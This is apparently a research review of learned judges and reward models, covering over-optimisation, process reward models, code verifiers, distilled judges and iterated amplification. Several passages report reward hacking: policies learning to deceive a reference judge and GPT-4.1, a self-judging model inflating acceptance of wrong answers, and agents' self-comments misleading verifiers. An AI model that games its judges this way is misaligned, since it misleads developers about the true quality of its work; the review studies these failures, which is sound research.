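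Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study heavy-tailed errors, whose extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution. They prove that if the errors are independent of true value and heavy-tailed enough compared with it, then as selection for high scores gets stronger, the average true value of the selected outputs eventually falls back to that of unselected ones. If the errors have sufficiently light tails and true value has no upper limit, the average keeps rising instead.

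They also sampled scores from two open-source reward models. Most of the samples looked light-tailed, though one, from random text, was ambiguous. This is indirect evidence, because they measured the distribution of scores rather than of errors.

The judge's errors may also be correlated with true value. If the two are jointly normal with equal standard deviations and a correlation of −0.5, half of the winning score is still error, but the best of 16 is worth only about 0.9. A strong enough negative correlation would make selection harmful, but such a judge would also rank ordinary candidates backwards, which a test would reveal. A test is less likely to catch a correlation that appears only among extreme outputs. Kwa and colleagues assume in their more reassuring results that errors are independent of true value, but they acknowledge that real errors probably are not.

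### Over-optimisation of reward models

Gao and colleagues needed far more judgments than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the reference judge and called it the gold model. They trained smaller reward models on its choices between pairs of answers, then optimised a language model against each one. The smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell, a pattern called over-optimisation.

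They measured how far the policy had moved from its starting point by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models give every output the same probability and grows as the probabilities diverge. For best-of-n sampling it is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.8 for 16 candidates and 5.9 for 1,000. If d is the square root of the divergence, these curves fit the gold score:

- best-of-n sampling: gain = d × (α − β × d)
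- reinforcement learning: gain = d × (α − β × log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. In best-of-n sampling, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data on up to 1,000 candidates, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

They attribute part of the shortfall in α to the selection effect derived above. They attribute most of β to outputs unlike the reward model's training data, in which features that usually accompany quality no longer do. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so their gold scores fell less under optimisation.

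Over-optimisation also occurs in methods that train the policy directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits the results of these methods, with GPT-4's verdicts used in place of the gold score.

Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that two reward models with equal error on a fixed test also withstand optimisation equally well. If this held generally, developers could rely on the test. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found a clear exception. They trained judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to reproduce the scores of a larger model, gpt-oss-120b. Some judges gave a score immediately, while others reasoned in writing first. On a fixed test, both kinds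 agreed with gpt-oss-120b to a fairly similar degree.

When the researchers trained policies against the immediate judges, the policies' scores from those judges rose but their scores from the reference fell, much as the puzzle-trained copy of Leela's network solved more puzzles but played worse. Policies trained against the reasoning judges scored highly with the reference too. But when the researchers read the outputs, they found that these policies had learned to deceive the reference judge. If they had looked only at the reference's scores, they would have concluded that the reasoning judges had solved the problem. The outputs also worked on a second judge, GPT-4.1. On a creative-writing benchmark that it judged, one policy with only 8 billion parameters won about 90 per cent of its comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash.

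### Judges without a reference answer

The selection effect also arises when a model judges its own answers. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters answer school mathematics problems and then judge its answers without seeing the correct ones. Training made the model more likely to give the answers it had accepted and less likely to give those it had rejected. A separate program checked the final answers against the correct ones, but neither the judge nor the training used its results.

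After two rounds, the judge accepted 94 per cent of answers, up from 72 per cent, while true accuracy stayed at about 20 per cent. The share of wrong answers that the original judge accepted rose from 65 per cent before training to 91 per cent afterwards. In a control experiment, Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of accepted ones. Accuracy rose by about three percentage points and the judge's acceptance rate did not inflate, so the judge's verdicts caused the problem, not the training method.

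The possible size of the gap depends on how often the policy is wrong:

acceptance rate − accuracy = (1 − accuracy) × share of wrong answers accepted − accuracy × share of correct answers rejected

The gap can therefore never exceed 1 − accuracy. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by making the policy answer without reasoning first. When the policy could reason first, it was right about 84 per cent of the time on a related set of problems, and the gap was only 9 points. A gap of 74 points can occur when a policy usually fails, as it might on work at the limit of its ability.

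Selection alone can produce a similar gap. Zhou had a smaller model write 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and kept the one the model judged best. The gap between the model's verdicts and hidden tests grew from 20 points for a single program to 59 points for the best of 16, while the share that passed the tests rose only from 27 to 29 per cent. Training had a less consistent effect. When Zhou repeated the mathematics experiment with a Gemma model, the acceptance rate rose in three of five runs.

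### Retraining the judge on current outputs

If a judge fails because optimisation produces unfamiliar outputs, it can be retrained on new verdicts on those outputs. Gao and colleagues calculated that this should add β × d × log k to the gold score if α and β stay the same and the policy covers the same total distance d in k equal rounds. Going from one round to two should add 0.69 × β × d, and from three to four only 0.29 × β × d. The loss through α remains, because a retrained judge still makes errors and selection still favours the outputs it overrates.

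In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested this over four rounds with small language models and a larger reward model as the reference. Retraining made the judges more robust and raised the policies' scores from the reference model, especially when each new judge learned from the data of all earlier rounds. For most versions of the method, the gains levelled off after about three rounds, and a little over-optimisation remained after the fourth. Starting each round from the original policy was most reliable but limited how far the policy could improve. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early over-optimisation.

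*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) showed that specially trained opponents, though otherwise weak players, could reliably beat a superhuman Go program. They won because the program systematically misjudged certain positions. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tried three ways to remove this weakness in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). They tested programs trained on examples of the misjudged positions, retrained a program against new opponents for nine rounds, and built another with a different network design. Retraining protected the programs well against the opponents they had trained on, but new opponents still beat them, often after far less training than the programs had received. Most failures were variations on the original misjudgement, which human amateurs easily learn to avoid.

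These opponents were looking for the program's mistakes, whereas ordinary training only optimises a language model for a high score. But the result shows that even a very strong judge can still have a systematic error after many corrections, and that a good record against past opponents is weak evidence of how it will perform against the next one.

### Limiting drift from a trusted policy

Developers often subtract a penalty from the score in proportion to the policy's KL divergence from a model whose outputs the judge can assess fairly well, to keep the policy close to that model. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. It did not improve the gold score at a given KL divergence, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings. To know when to stop training, developers would still need some verdicts from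 the reference judge.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how far a policy should move given the amount of data behind its judge. In their model, the true values of possible responses are independent and normally distributed, and the judge learns from M comparisons between pairs of responses. They prove an upper limit on the gain:

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

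Here σ is the standard deviation of true value, K is the allowed divergence, and p is the fraction of responses relevant to a given prompt. With 16 candidates, K is about 1.8, and the first term limits the gain to 1.9 standard deviations, close to the 1.77 that a perfect judge achieves. The second term applies because the data contain no information about responses that nobody compared. Once K exceeds this term, diverging further cannot raise the limit and risks over-optimisation.

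Since M appears inside a logarithm and a square root, extra data raise the limit slowly. If the gain were proportional to √(log M), increasing the number of comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, would raise it by only about 40 per cent. In experiments over this range with a 70-billion-parameter reference judge, the peak gain did flatten in this way. For the smallest reward model, √(log M) explained 99.2 per cent of the variation and log M explained 99.0 per cent, so these results are clearer evidence of diminishing returns than of the exact formula.

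A limit on divergence can also fail completely if the errors are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues prove that a policy can then reach an arbitrarily high average score with a divergence as close to zero as one likes. Suppose the original policy produces a worthless output once in a million answers, and the judge overrates it by 10,000 points. Raising its frequency to one in a thousand adds about 10 points to the average score but only about 0.006 to the divergence, compared with 1.8 for best-of-16 sampling. Capping the judge's scores prevents this failure, but the judge can still be wrong within the allowed range.

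### Combining several judges

Averaging several judges reduces their errors if they make different mistakes. The table extends the earlier example, in which the program keeps the best of 16 candidates and each judge's errors have a standard deviation of 1:

| Judges | Expected score | True value | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Average of three, independent errors | 2.04 | 1.53 | 0.51 |
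| Average of three, errors correlated at 0.5 | 2.28 | 1.37 | 0.91 |
| Average of very many, errors correlated at 0.5 | 2.16 | 1.44 | 0.72 |

When the judges' errors are correlated, a third of the winning score is still error even with an unlimited number of judges, because averaging cannot remove a mistake that all the judges share.

Zhou's results suggest that language-model judges make many of the same mistakes, and that a policy can learn to exploit them. When Zhou trained the policy against only the Qwen judge, the share of its wrong answers accepted by a panel of Qwen, Llama and Gemma models rose from 44 to 55 per cent. The panel accepted an answer only if all three models did. When Zhou used the panel's verdict as the reward instead, that share rose from 41 to 73 per cent, and the share accepted by a larger Qwen model not used in training rose from 56 to 85 per cent.

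### Searching at judging time

A judge can also search for longer before each verdict. In Go, this made the programs lose less often to the specially trained opponents. But Tseng and colleagues found that some opponents still won many games when the programs searched far longer than they need to for superhuman play, and *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* concludes that more search alone is unlikely to remove the weakness. The search still relies on the network to evaluate the positions where it stops, so it can correct such a misjudgement only by continuing until the consequences are clear.

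The evidence on written reasoning is mixed. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a 2026 survey, describes an experiment in which reasoning judges beat immediate judges on validation tests, but their advantage shrank and often reversed once developers trained policies against them. Liu, Yu and colleagues found a lasting advantage as measured by their reference judge, but only when the reasoning judges had learned from the reference's written reasoning as well as its scores. The reasoning judges also needed at least as much computing as the policies they were judging.

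How the judge uses its extra reasoning may matter more than how much reasoning it does. When Zhou told the Qwen judge to recompute each answer before deciding, it still accepted 72 per cent of wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's, it accepted 1.2 per cent, even though the policy's answer was visible throughout. For the training reward, Zhou also used a stricter version in which the judge solved the problem without seeing the policy's answer. This version accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, but the policy's accuracy stayed roughly the same.

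A judge that solves each problem independently and accepts only answers that match its own can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake, so the share of wrong answers it accepts cannot exceed its own error rate on those problems. Zhou's judge solved 93 per cent of the problems, which puts the limit at 7 per cent. The experiment favoured this method because the judge could reason, while the policy had to answer without reasoning. In the repetition with Gemma, the independent judge could write up to 2,048 tokens and the ordinary judge only 256, so some of the independent judge's advantage there may have come from the extra computation.

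On the coding problems, where the judges were less reliable solvers, committing to an answer first helped less. It reduced the gap for a judge with 8 billion parameters from 38 to 23 points, but increased it from 59 to 64 points for one with 1.7 billion, whose own solutions were mostly wrong. If a judge can solve only 30 per cent of the problems, the method guarantees only that it will accept at most 70 per cent of wrong answers, and it would reject most of the correct ones. The method also needs answers that a program can compare exactly, which rules out business plans and essays.

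## Do learned judges outside games match the procedures they imitate?

Outside games, developers use fast judges in place of several slower processes. In mathematics, a network predicts how often a language model would go on to solve a problem from a partial solution. In programming, a network predicts whether a code change would pass its tests. In general judging, a small model predicts the verdict of a larger one. The fast judges match the slower processes fairly closely on routine material but do much worse on hard problems. In mathematics, the slower process also measures how often the model succeeds, which is slightly different from what its users want to know.

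### Labelling a step by finishing the solution

A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a written solution, while an outcome reward model gives a single score to the whole. People can label the steps, but this is slow and expensive. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced them with a procedure inspired by Monte Carlo tree search:

1. Take a problem with a known answer and a solution divided into steps.
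2. Cut the solution off after one step and have a language model write several continuations from there.
3. Compare the final answer of each continuation with the known answer.
4. Use the share of right answers as the label for that step.

If six of eight continuations reach the right answer, the step's label is 6/8, or 0.75. This is a soft label. Wang and colleagues also used hard labels, which are 1 if at least one continuation succeeds and 0 if none does, so the same step would get a 1. The PRM receives only the problem and the steps so far, and learns to predict the label. With soft labels, training often reduces this loss:

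loss = −[label × log(prediction) + (1 − label) × log(1 − prediction)]

For a label of 0.75, the loss is lowest when the prediction is also 0.75. Labelling every step of a ten-step solution takes 80 continuations, while the trained PRM needs none.

The labelling procedure is a search, because it generates continuations and uses their results to judge the step. It is much simpler than a chess engine's search. A soft label averages the results and a hard label takes the best one, but no opponent looks for a reply that refutes the step. One advantage over most chess searches is that each continuation runs to the end of the problem, where a program can check the answer, so the procedure doesn't need a static evaluator at its horizon.

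Eight continuations give only a rough estimate of a step's success rate. If the true rate is 75 per cent, four or fewer will succeed about one time in nine, giving the step a label of 0.5 or less. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) therefore trains a PRM to predict a distribution over the success rate, much as the ChessBench networks predict a distribution over win chances.

### How closely the scores match the success rates

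Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, tested PRMs against fresh continuations. They grouped predictions of similar size, compared the average prediction in each group with the actual success rate, and averaged the differences. On 500 high-school mathematics problems from the MATH dataset, the average error ranged from 0.10 to 0.28, depending on which language model wrote the solutions. On the harder AIME competition problems of 2024 and 2025, it ranged from 0.24 to 0.51. Most errors were overestimates.

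These figures overstate the imitation gap. Alibaba's Qwen team trained the main PRM in the test on filtered hard labels, not on success rates. The PRM also gives a partial solution the same score whichever model will continue it, though a strong model may usually succeed from a point where a weak one usually fails. On MATH, the PRM's error was smallest for a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters and largest for a Llama model with 1 billion.

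Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, separate the two sources of error:

score − current model's success rate = (score − labelling model's success rate) + (labelling model's success rate − current model's success rate)

Suppose the PRM gives a step 0.80, the model that produced the labels succeeds from that step 75 per cent of the time, and the model now in use succeeds from it 40 per cent of the time. The total error is 0.40, but only 0.05 of it comes from the PRM's failure to match its reference.

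Qiao and colleagues measured the first part alone by training a PRM on mathematics problems with images and testing it against the model that had supplied the labels. The PRM's errors were scattered around zero on new problems from a collection used in training, but were substantially larger on a geometry collection left out of training. When a smaller model wrote the continuations instead, the PRM's scores were too high on average, especially on unfamiliar problems. As in chess, the learned judge matches its reference best when the test resembles the training data.

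Overestimates do little harm if a program only needs to rank solutions, since adding the same amount to every score leaves the order unchanged. They matter when it uses the score to decide how much work to do. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the number needed for a chance C of at least one success is:

number of attempts = log(1 − C) / log(1 − p), rounded up

For a 99 per cent chance of at least one correct attempt, this gives 4 attempts if p is 0.75 and 21 if p is 0.2. When Park and colleagues used the uncorrected PRM to set the number of attempts for the small Llama model, the model almost always made only one attempt and solved 22.8 per cent of the MATH problems. It solved 47.6 per cent when it made 64 attempts at every problem and the PRM was used to pick one.

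They then retrained the PRM's last layer on each language model's success rates and had the program use a cautious estimate that the true rate should exceed about nine times in ten. This version solved 46.2 per cent with 64 per cent of the attempts, and reduced the average error on AIME to below 0.10 for every model. The low error is less impressive for the small Llama model, which solved only 0.4 per cent of those problems per attempt, because a PRM that always predicted failure would have had almost no error there.

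### When a wrong step leads to the right answer

Suppose a problem says that Maya buys five boxes of 12 pens and gives away 17, and asks how many she has left. A partial solution contains the step "5 × 12 = 50". Six of eight continuations recalculate the product, get 60 and correctly answer 43. The other two carry on from 50 and answer 33. The step's label is therefore 0.75, although the step is wrong. The label may accurately predict how often the language model will go on to answer correctly, but it misjudges the step itself, and a PRM that matched its labels perfectly would make the same mistake.

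Hard labels can make this worse. If a language model recovers from a wrong step 10 per cent of the time, the chance that at least one continuation succeeds is 34 per cent with four continuations, 57 per cent with eight and 81 per cent with sixteen. Wang and colleagues saw a similar effect when they labelled by hand 160 steps from solutions to GSM8K, a set of school word problems. With four continuations, the hard labels agreed with the human ones 86 per cent of the time. Adding more continuations reduced that agreement but brought the soft labels closer to the human ones.

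A correct step can also get the wrong label. If the problem is so hard that only 5 per cent of continuations from a correct step succeed, all eight will fail about two times in three, and the hard label will be 0.

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), from the Qwen team, compares process reward models (PRMs) trained on different labels, using two tests. In ProcessBench, the PRM must find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the PRM's accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on correct ones, so a PRM can't score well by approving everything. In the best-of-8 test, a program picks the solution that the PRM rates highest out of eight and checks only its final answer.

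| Source of the labels | Labelled solutions | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled continuations, *Math-Shepherd* data | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Sampled continuations, Qwen data | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Verdicts of a 72-billion-parameter language model | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The PRM trained on human labels was by far the best at detecting errors, despite having the fewest training examples. The PRM trained on the larger set of sampled labels was best at choosing among eight solutions, but the differences were small, and picking the most common answer scored 66.2 per cent, higher than all four PRMs. Zhang and colleagues explain that the two rankings differ because sampled continuations estimate whether a solution will end in the right answer, which is all the best-of-8 test checks.

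The difference is largest for solutions that reach the right answer by a wrong route. ProcessBench has 259 of these from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad problems. The PRM trained on *Math-Shepherd* labels found the wrong step in 1.2 per cent of them, and the one trained on human labels found it in 28.2 per cent. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) accordingly treats telling right answers from wrong ones and finding faulty steps as separate abilities that need separate tests.

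Zhang and colleagues improved the sampled labels by keeping a solution only if the continuations and the 72-billion-parameter judge agreed on where the first error was. This removed about 60 per cent of the data, but a PRM trained on the rest did about as well as one trained on all of the judge's verdicts. Their final models, trained on labels filtered this way, scored 73.5 on ProcessBench with 7 billion parameters and 78.3 with 72 billion. PRMs trained on sampled labels alone still do poorly; one in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) averages 27.7, with 38.8 on MATH and 17.9 on olympiad problems.

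The filtered labels' good results did not carry over to harder work. For *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), mathematicians graded 1,860 steps in 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote for recent olympiad problems. On the task of finding the first error, the larger Qwen PRM fell from 78.3 to 37.3. GPT-5 scored 69.7, although it had written some of the solutions. The weaker judges failed mainly because they marked nearly every step as correct.

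Most of these problems ask for a proof or another open-ended answer. The labelling procedure is of little use here because it requires a final answer that a program can compare with a known one. A proof can also reach a true conclusion through an unjustified lemma, and the graders counted such a step as wrong.

### Predicting whether a patch passes its tests

A patch is a proposed change to a program's code. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) distinguishes execution-based verifiers, which run the patched program, usually on unit tests, from execution-free verifiers, which judge the patch without running anything. Developers train an execution-free verifier by running tests on many patches and teaching a model to predict the results from the problem report, the patch and often the coding agent's record of its work.

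Scoring patches without running them can save a lot of work. Each execution may need its own isolated copy of the software, and *Agentic Interpretation* (2026) estimates that a single training run for a coding agent requires on the order of 100,000 patch evaluations. But according to *Dockerless* (2026), most trained patch scorers work from a fixed prompt and never inspect the rest of the code. Such a scorer may be unable to tell, for example, that another part of the program calls the changed function with an empty list.

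A verifier can be accurate on a mixed set of patches yet have no basis for choosing between two patches for the same problem. Suppose half the patches are for easy problems, where 90 per cent pass, and half are for hard problems, where 10 per cent pass. A verifier that ignores the patch and predicts success on every easy problem and failure on every hard one is right 90 per cent of the time. *Agentic Interpretation* guards against this by drawing most of its 128 test patches from problems with both accepted and rejected submissions, and by including equal numbers of accepted and rejected patches overall.

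A better test for this purpose is how often a verifier picks a correct patch from several candidates. *R2E-Gym* (2025) used this test to compare both kinds of verifier and found that each did substantially better with more candidates to choose from. In Zhou's coding experiment, by contrast, using a language model to choose among 16 programs barely helped, but that model had not been specially trained on test results.

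Running tests is also fallible as a reference. *R2E-Gym* reports that many tests written by AI agents give the same result for correct and incorrect patches, so they do not help to choose between them. A few tests are "toxic", passing incorrect patches and failing correct ones. Toxic tests are generally rare, but they made up as many as 10 per cent of the tests for a small subset of problems. The researchers also trained execution-free verifiers with parts of the agent's record removed, and found that the agent's comments on its own work could mislead this kind of verifier.

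The two kinds of verifier can be worth combining because they make different mistakes. Suppose the tests eliminate six of eight patches and leave one correct and one incorrect patch tied. Choosing between them at random succeeds half the time. An execution-free verifier that ranks the correct patch higher in 70 per cent of such pairs raises the success rate to 70 per cent, even if it would have done badly with all eight. The gain disappears if the tests and the verifier miss the same fault.

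The execution-free verifier can also run first, to remove hopeless candidates before further checks. *LatentSift* (2026) builds on such combinations and filters candidates by the coding model's internal activity before a verifier that needs more computation examines them. *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, distinguishes verifiers that score each patch separately from those that compare patches directly. Separate scoring, as in SWE-RM, requires scores that are comparable across patches. Direct comparison avoids that requirement but takes more calls to the verifier. Sixteen patches need 16 separate scores, or 120 comparisons to cover every pair.

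Some recent verifiers fall between a fixed-prompt scorer and a full test run. Dockerless explores the code with tools before giving a verdict, but does not need a working copy of the software. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) applies a similar idea to single actions by a coding agent. In a case study, one verifier is given only the proposed actions, while another is also given what each action's tool call would return. The second verifier in effect searches one ply ahead, but would still miss a fault that appears three actions later.

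### Immediate scores and written reasoning

A scalar reward model reads a piece of work and immediately outputs a number. A generative reward model writes a critique or compares the alternatives in words before giving its judgment. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review, reports that generative models adapt better to unfamiliar data. Many comparisons between the two types also change the underlying model or its training, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from writing before judging.

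Zhang and colleagues built their 72-billion-parameter PRM from a mathematics model of the same size. When they prompted the original model to act as a judge, it scored 45.5 on ProcessBench, while the PRM, which gives its scores without first writing an analysis, reached 78.3. Training on good labels therefore helped more than the chance to write an analysis. But OpenAI's o1-mini, a model trained to reason at length, scored 87.9 without any training from Zhang and colleagues on ProcessBench's task.

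The same study also directly measures an imitation gap. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the language model that supplied the verdicts in the third row of the table above, scored 61.2 on ProcessBench, while the PRM trained on its verdicts scored 46.5. On Omni-MATH, Qwen located the first error in 36.6 per cent of flawed solutions and the PRM in 22.3 per cent, but the PRM was slightly better at accepting correct solutions. The PRM is about a tenth of Qwen's size, so the gap may come from having fewer parameters as well as from not writing anything down.

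A student can also do better than its teacher. The final 7-billion-parameter PRM beat Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which had helped filter its labels, by 12 points. The sampled continuations supplied information that the teacher's verdicts lacked. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), a PRM trained on a language model's own evaluations, without human labels, beat the same kind of judge by 8 to 14 points on the ProcessBench collections. This may be because training averages out some of the teacher's inconsistent mistakes.

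In *VERDICT*, Kalra and Tang (2025) compare GPT-4o judging alone with GPT-4o judging through software they made. On JudgeBench, where a judge must pick the objectively correct response from each pair, GPT-4o alone scored 56.6 per cent. Its score rose to 63.6 per cent when four further calls to GPT-4o first argued for and against each response, but o1-preview still did much better, at 75.4 per cent. On 450 easier questions about whether a request was safe to answer, a similar arrangement scored 96.4 per cent and GPT-4o alone scored 96.0, a difference of two questions.

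Whether extra reasoning helps a judge seems to depend on how developers train it. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) trains a generative judge on the quality of its criteria, its judgment on each criterion and its final preference. A 4-billion-parameter version was competitive with 8-billion-parameter generative judges. The reasoning judges of Liu, Yu and colleagues likewise needed training on the reference judge's written reasoning to better withstand optimisation against them.

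### A distilled judge in production

LinkedIn uses a distilled judge to check its search results. *SAGE* (Le, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Product experts wrote a policy for grading how well a result fits a search, from 0 to 4, and graded a few hundred examples. The researchers put the policy in the prompt of the teacher, OpenAI's o3 model. They then trained a student with 8 billion parameters on 312,000 of the teacher's judgments. The student costs about 1/92 as much to run as the teacher and can grade tens of millions of results a day.

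They measured agreement by weighted kappa:

kappa = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

A difference of two grades counts twice as much as a difference of one. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0.

| Pair of judges | Job search | People search |
|---|---|---|
| Two human experts | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Teacher and humans | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Student and humans | 0.72 | 0.73 |
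| Student and teacher | not reported | 0.81 |

The student agrees with people almost as well as its teacher does. In people search, more of the student's shortfall from human agreement came from the teacher than from distillation. But the teacher's figures are probably somewhat too high. The researchers revised the policy in response to disagreements on the graded examples, and experts corrected some of their own grades after the teacher pointed to evidence they had missed. Those corrections alone raised agreement in people search from 0.67 to 0.71. They may well have made the grades more accurate, but after these changes the examples were no longer an independent test.

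LinkedIn also distilled the student into an even smaller model that outputs a single token and ranks results as people search. This model's kappa with the student is 0.77. The student has also been useful for monitoring. During one fault, the share of poor matches among the top ten results rose by 40 per cent in a week, while the measure based on users' clicks and applications hardly changed.

### What the slower process adds

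The slower processes in these cases differ in how much they can find out about the future:

| Fast judge | Slower process | What the slower process adds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen PRM tested by Park and colleagues | Sampled continuations with checked answers | Search | Average error of 0.10–0.28 on MATH and 0.24–0.51 on AIME |
| Language model judging code in Zhou's experiment | Hidden tests | Execution | Verdicts 20 points too favourable for single programs and 59 for the best of 16 |
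| PRM that Zhang and colleagues trained on a language model's verdicts | The language model itself | A larger model | F1 of 46.5, compared with 61.2 for the larger model |
| GPT-4o alone in Kalra and Tang's test | GPT-4o with arguments for and against | More calls to the same model | 56.6% correct, compared with 63.6% |
| Student judge of Le and colleagues | o3 with a written policy | A larger model | Kappa of 0.81 with the teacher in people search |

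The results use different scales, so they can't be used to rank the judges. How useful a close match would be also depends on the procedure being imitated. Running tests or following possible continuations can reveal consequences that aren't visible in the work itself, though these procedures sometimes give the wrong verdict. A larger model may reason further about the work, but unless it runs something or follows continuations, it has only the same text as the judge that imitates it.

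LinkedIn's student model needs little foresight, because whether a job advertisement matches a query for entry-level analyst jobs depends mostly on what the advertisement says. Le and colleagues restricted the judge to this question and left other considerations, such as users' preferences, to separate parts of the system. The student's success is good evidence that a small model can learn to apply a written standard, but its task doesn't test whether a small model can predict the result of a lookahead search.

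## How do amplification and approval-based training supply foresight?

An overseer who can't search may still get help predicting where a piece of work will lead. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard question into parts and consults copies of an AI model about each part. In approval-based training, an overseer predicts how useful an action will be later, and the AI system learns from that prediction instead of from the actual outcome. In hindsight simulation, evaluators see a simulated outcome before giving their judgment. All three methods depend on predictions about the world, which can't be calculated from a known set of rules as they can in games.

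### Splitting a question into parts

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed iterated amplification for tasks that a person can neither do nor judge alone. One example is choosing between two designs for a city's transit system. A quick human judgment may be poor, and it takes ten years to get data on how such systems turn out. But a person could ask an AI model to estimate each design's cost, forecast its ridership and look for risks, and then weigh the answers.

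The method runs four processes at once:

1. A person takes a question and asks the current model a series of sub-questions, reading each answer before asking the next. The person then combines the answers into a final one.
2. A second model learns to predict what the person does, including which sub-questions to ask and how to combine the answers.
3. The second model takes the person's place and, with copies of the first model, answers many more questions.
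4. The first model learns to give those final answers directly, without seeing any sub-answers.

At first the model answers at random, so the person can correctly answer only the questions they could answer alone. The model learns to copy those answers, which lets the person answer slightly harder questions with its help, and the process repeats. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) uses Amp(M) to mean a person answering questions with access to a model M, and describes the basic method as repeatedly training M to imitate Amp(M).

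One of the five test tasks is a small lookahead problem. A table lists which item comes after each of 64 items, and the model must work out where a given item leads after a certain number of steps. For 13 steps, the questioner asks the model where the item leads after 6 steps, asks where the resulting item leads after 6 more, and looks up the last step in the table. The model then trains on the 13-step answer. Each level of splitting roughly halves the number of steps, so a jump of 63 takes five levels. The other tasks include finding the shortest route through a network and working out a variable's value from a chain of definitions.

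The model learned all five tasks almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers, though each question took about twice as much computation. Amplification needed 6,000 to 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question, depending on the task, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. These are early results from small networks, and a hand-written program replaced the person. They show that the training process can work when good ways of splitting the questions are already known, but not whether people can find such ways for real problems.

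### The AlphaZero loop without a game

In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, an essay first posted in 2017, Christiano compares amplification with AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that preceded AlphaZero. Like expert iteration, both repeatedly train a fast network to reproduce the results of a slower process that uses that network.

| Part of the loop | AlphaZero | Iterated amplification |
|---|---|---|
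| Fast judge | Policy and value network | Model answering alone |
| Slow process | Tree search guided by the network | Person consulting copies of the model |
| Distillation | Network learns from the search and from game results | Model learns the combined answers |
| What follows from an action | The rules give it exactly | The person or the model predicts it |
| Independent check | The result of the game | None, apart from facts that someone can look up |

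After distillation, the model is like a static evaluator. It receives only the question and must do in one pass what previously took several consultations. Like chess networks, it has an imitation gap. In the experiments by Christiano and colleagues, the model was always less accurate than the amplified system it was learning from.

The comparison does not hold for the last two rows of the table. A search program can compute exactly which position follows each move, whereas a model asked how many people will use a new railway line gives a forecast. Splitting the question adds foresight only if some of the sub-questions are about consequences and the model has the knowledge to answer them. In the toy tasks, the researchers supplied correct answers to the most basic questions, such as which item comes next, and these answers served the same purpose as the rules of a game.

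A simulated game of Go also has a winner, even when both sides play badly. Charlie Steiner, commenting on *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, pointed out that this gives the program a signal that amplification lacks. Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero was "better-grounded" and more likely to be stable, and said that this concern had partly motivated the experiments. In amplification, the only standard for a good answer is the way the person splits questions and combines the results. If the person never asks whether a new function can handle an empty list, the model learns to approve code without checking for that, and there is no game result to reveal the mistake.

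AlexMennen (2018), in *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment*, adds that people usually measure a Go program's success on a single scale, so a program that wins more games is better at what its developers want. A transit adviser, however, could get better at forecasting and still give too little weight to the people who depend on the buses.

Christiano hoped that a model with roughly the right aims would keep them if it simply thought for longer, whereas he expected a powerful search for an imperfectly specified goal to be unsafe. One commenter replied that the training step looked like the hardest part to make safe, since a model can learn to reproduce good answers without becoming trustworthy on new questions. In the AlphaGo Zero essay, Christiano called finding a safe way to amplify a model tractable, but in *Capability amplification* (2019) he judged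 capability amplification less tractable than the other research problems he had outlined.

### When fifty sub-answers all have to be right

Suppose a person splits a question into 50 parts and the model gets each part right 98 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent and the final answer needs all 50 parts, the chance of getting it right is 0.98^50, or about 36 per cent.

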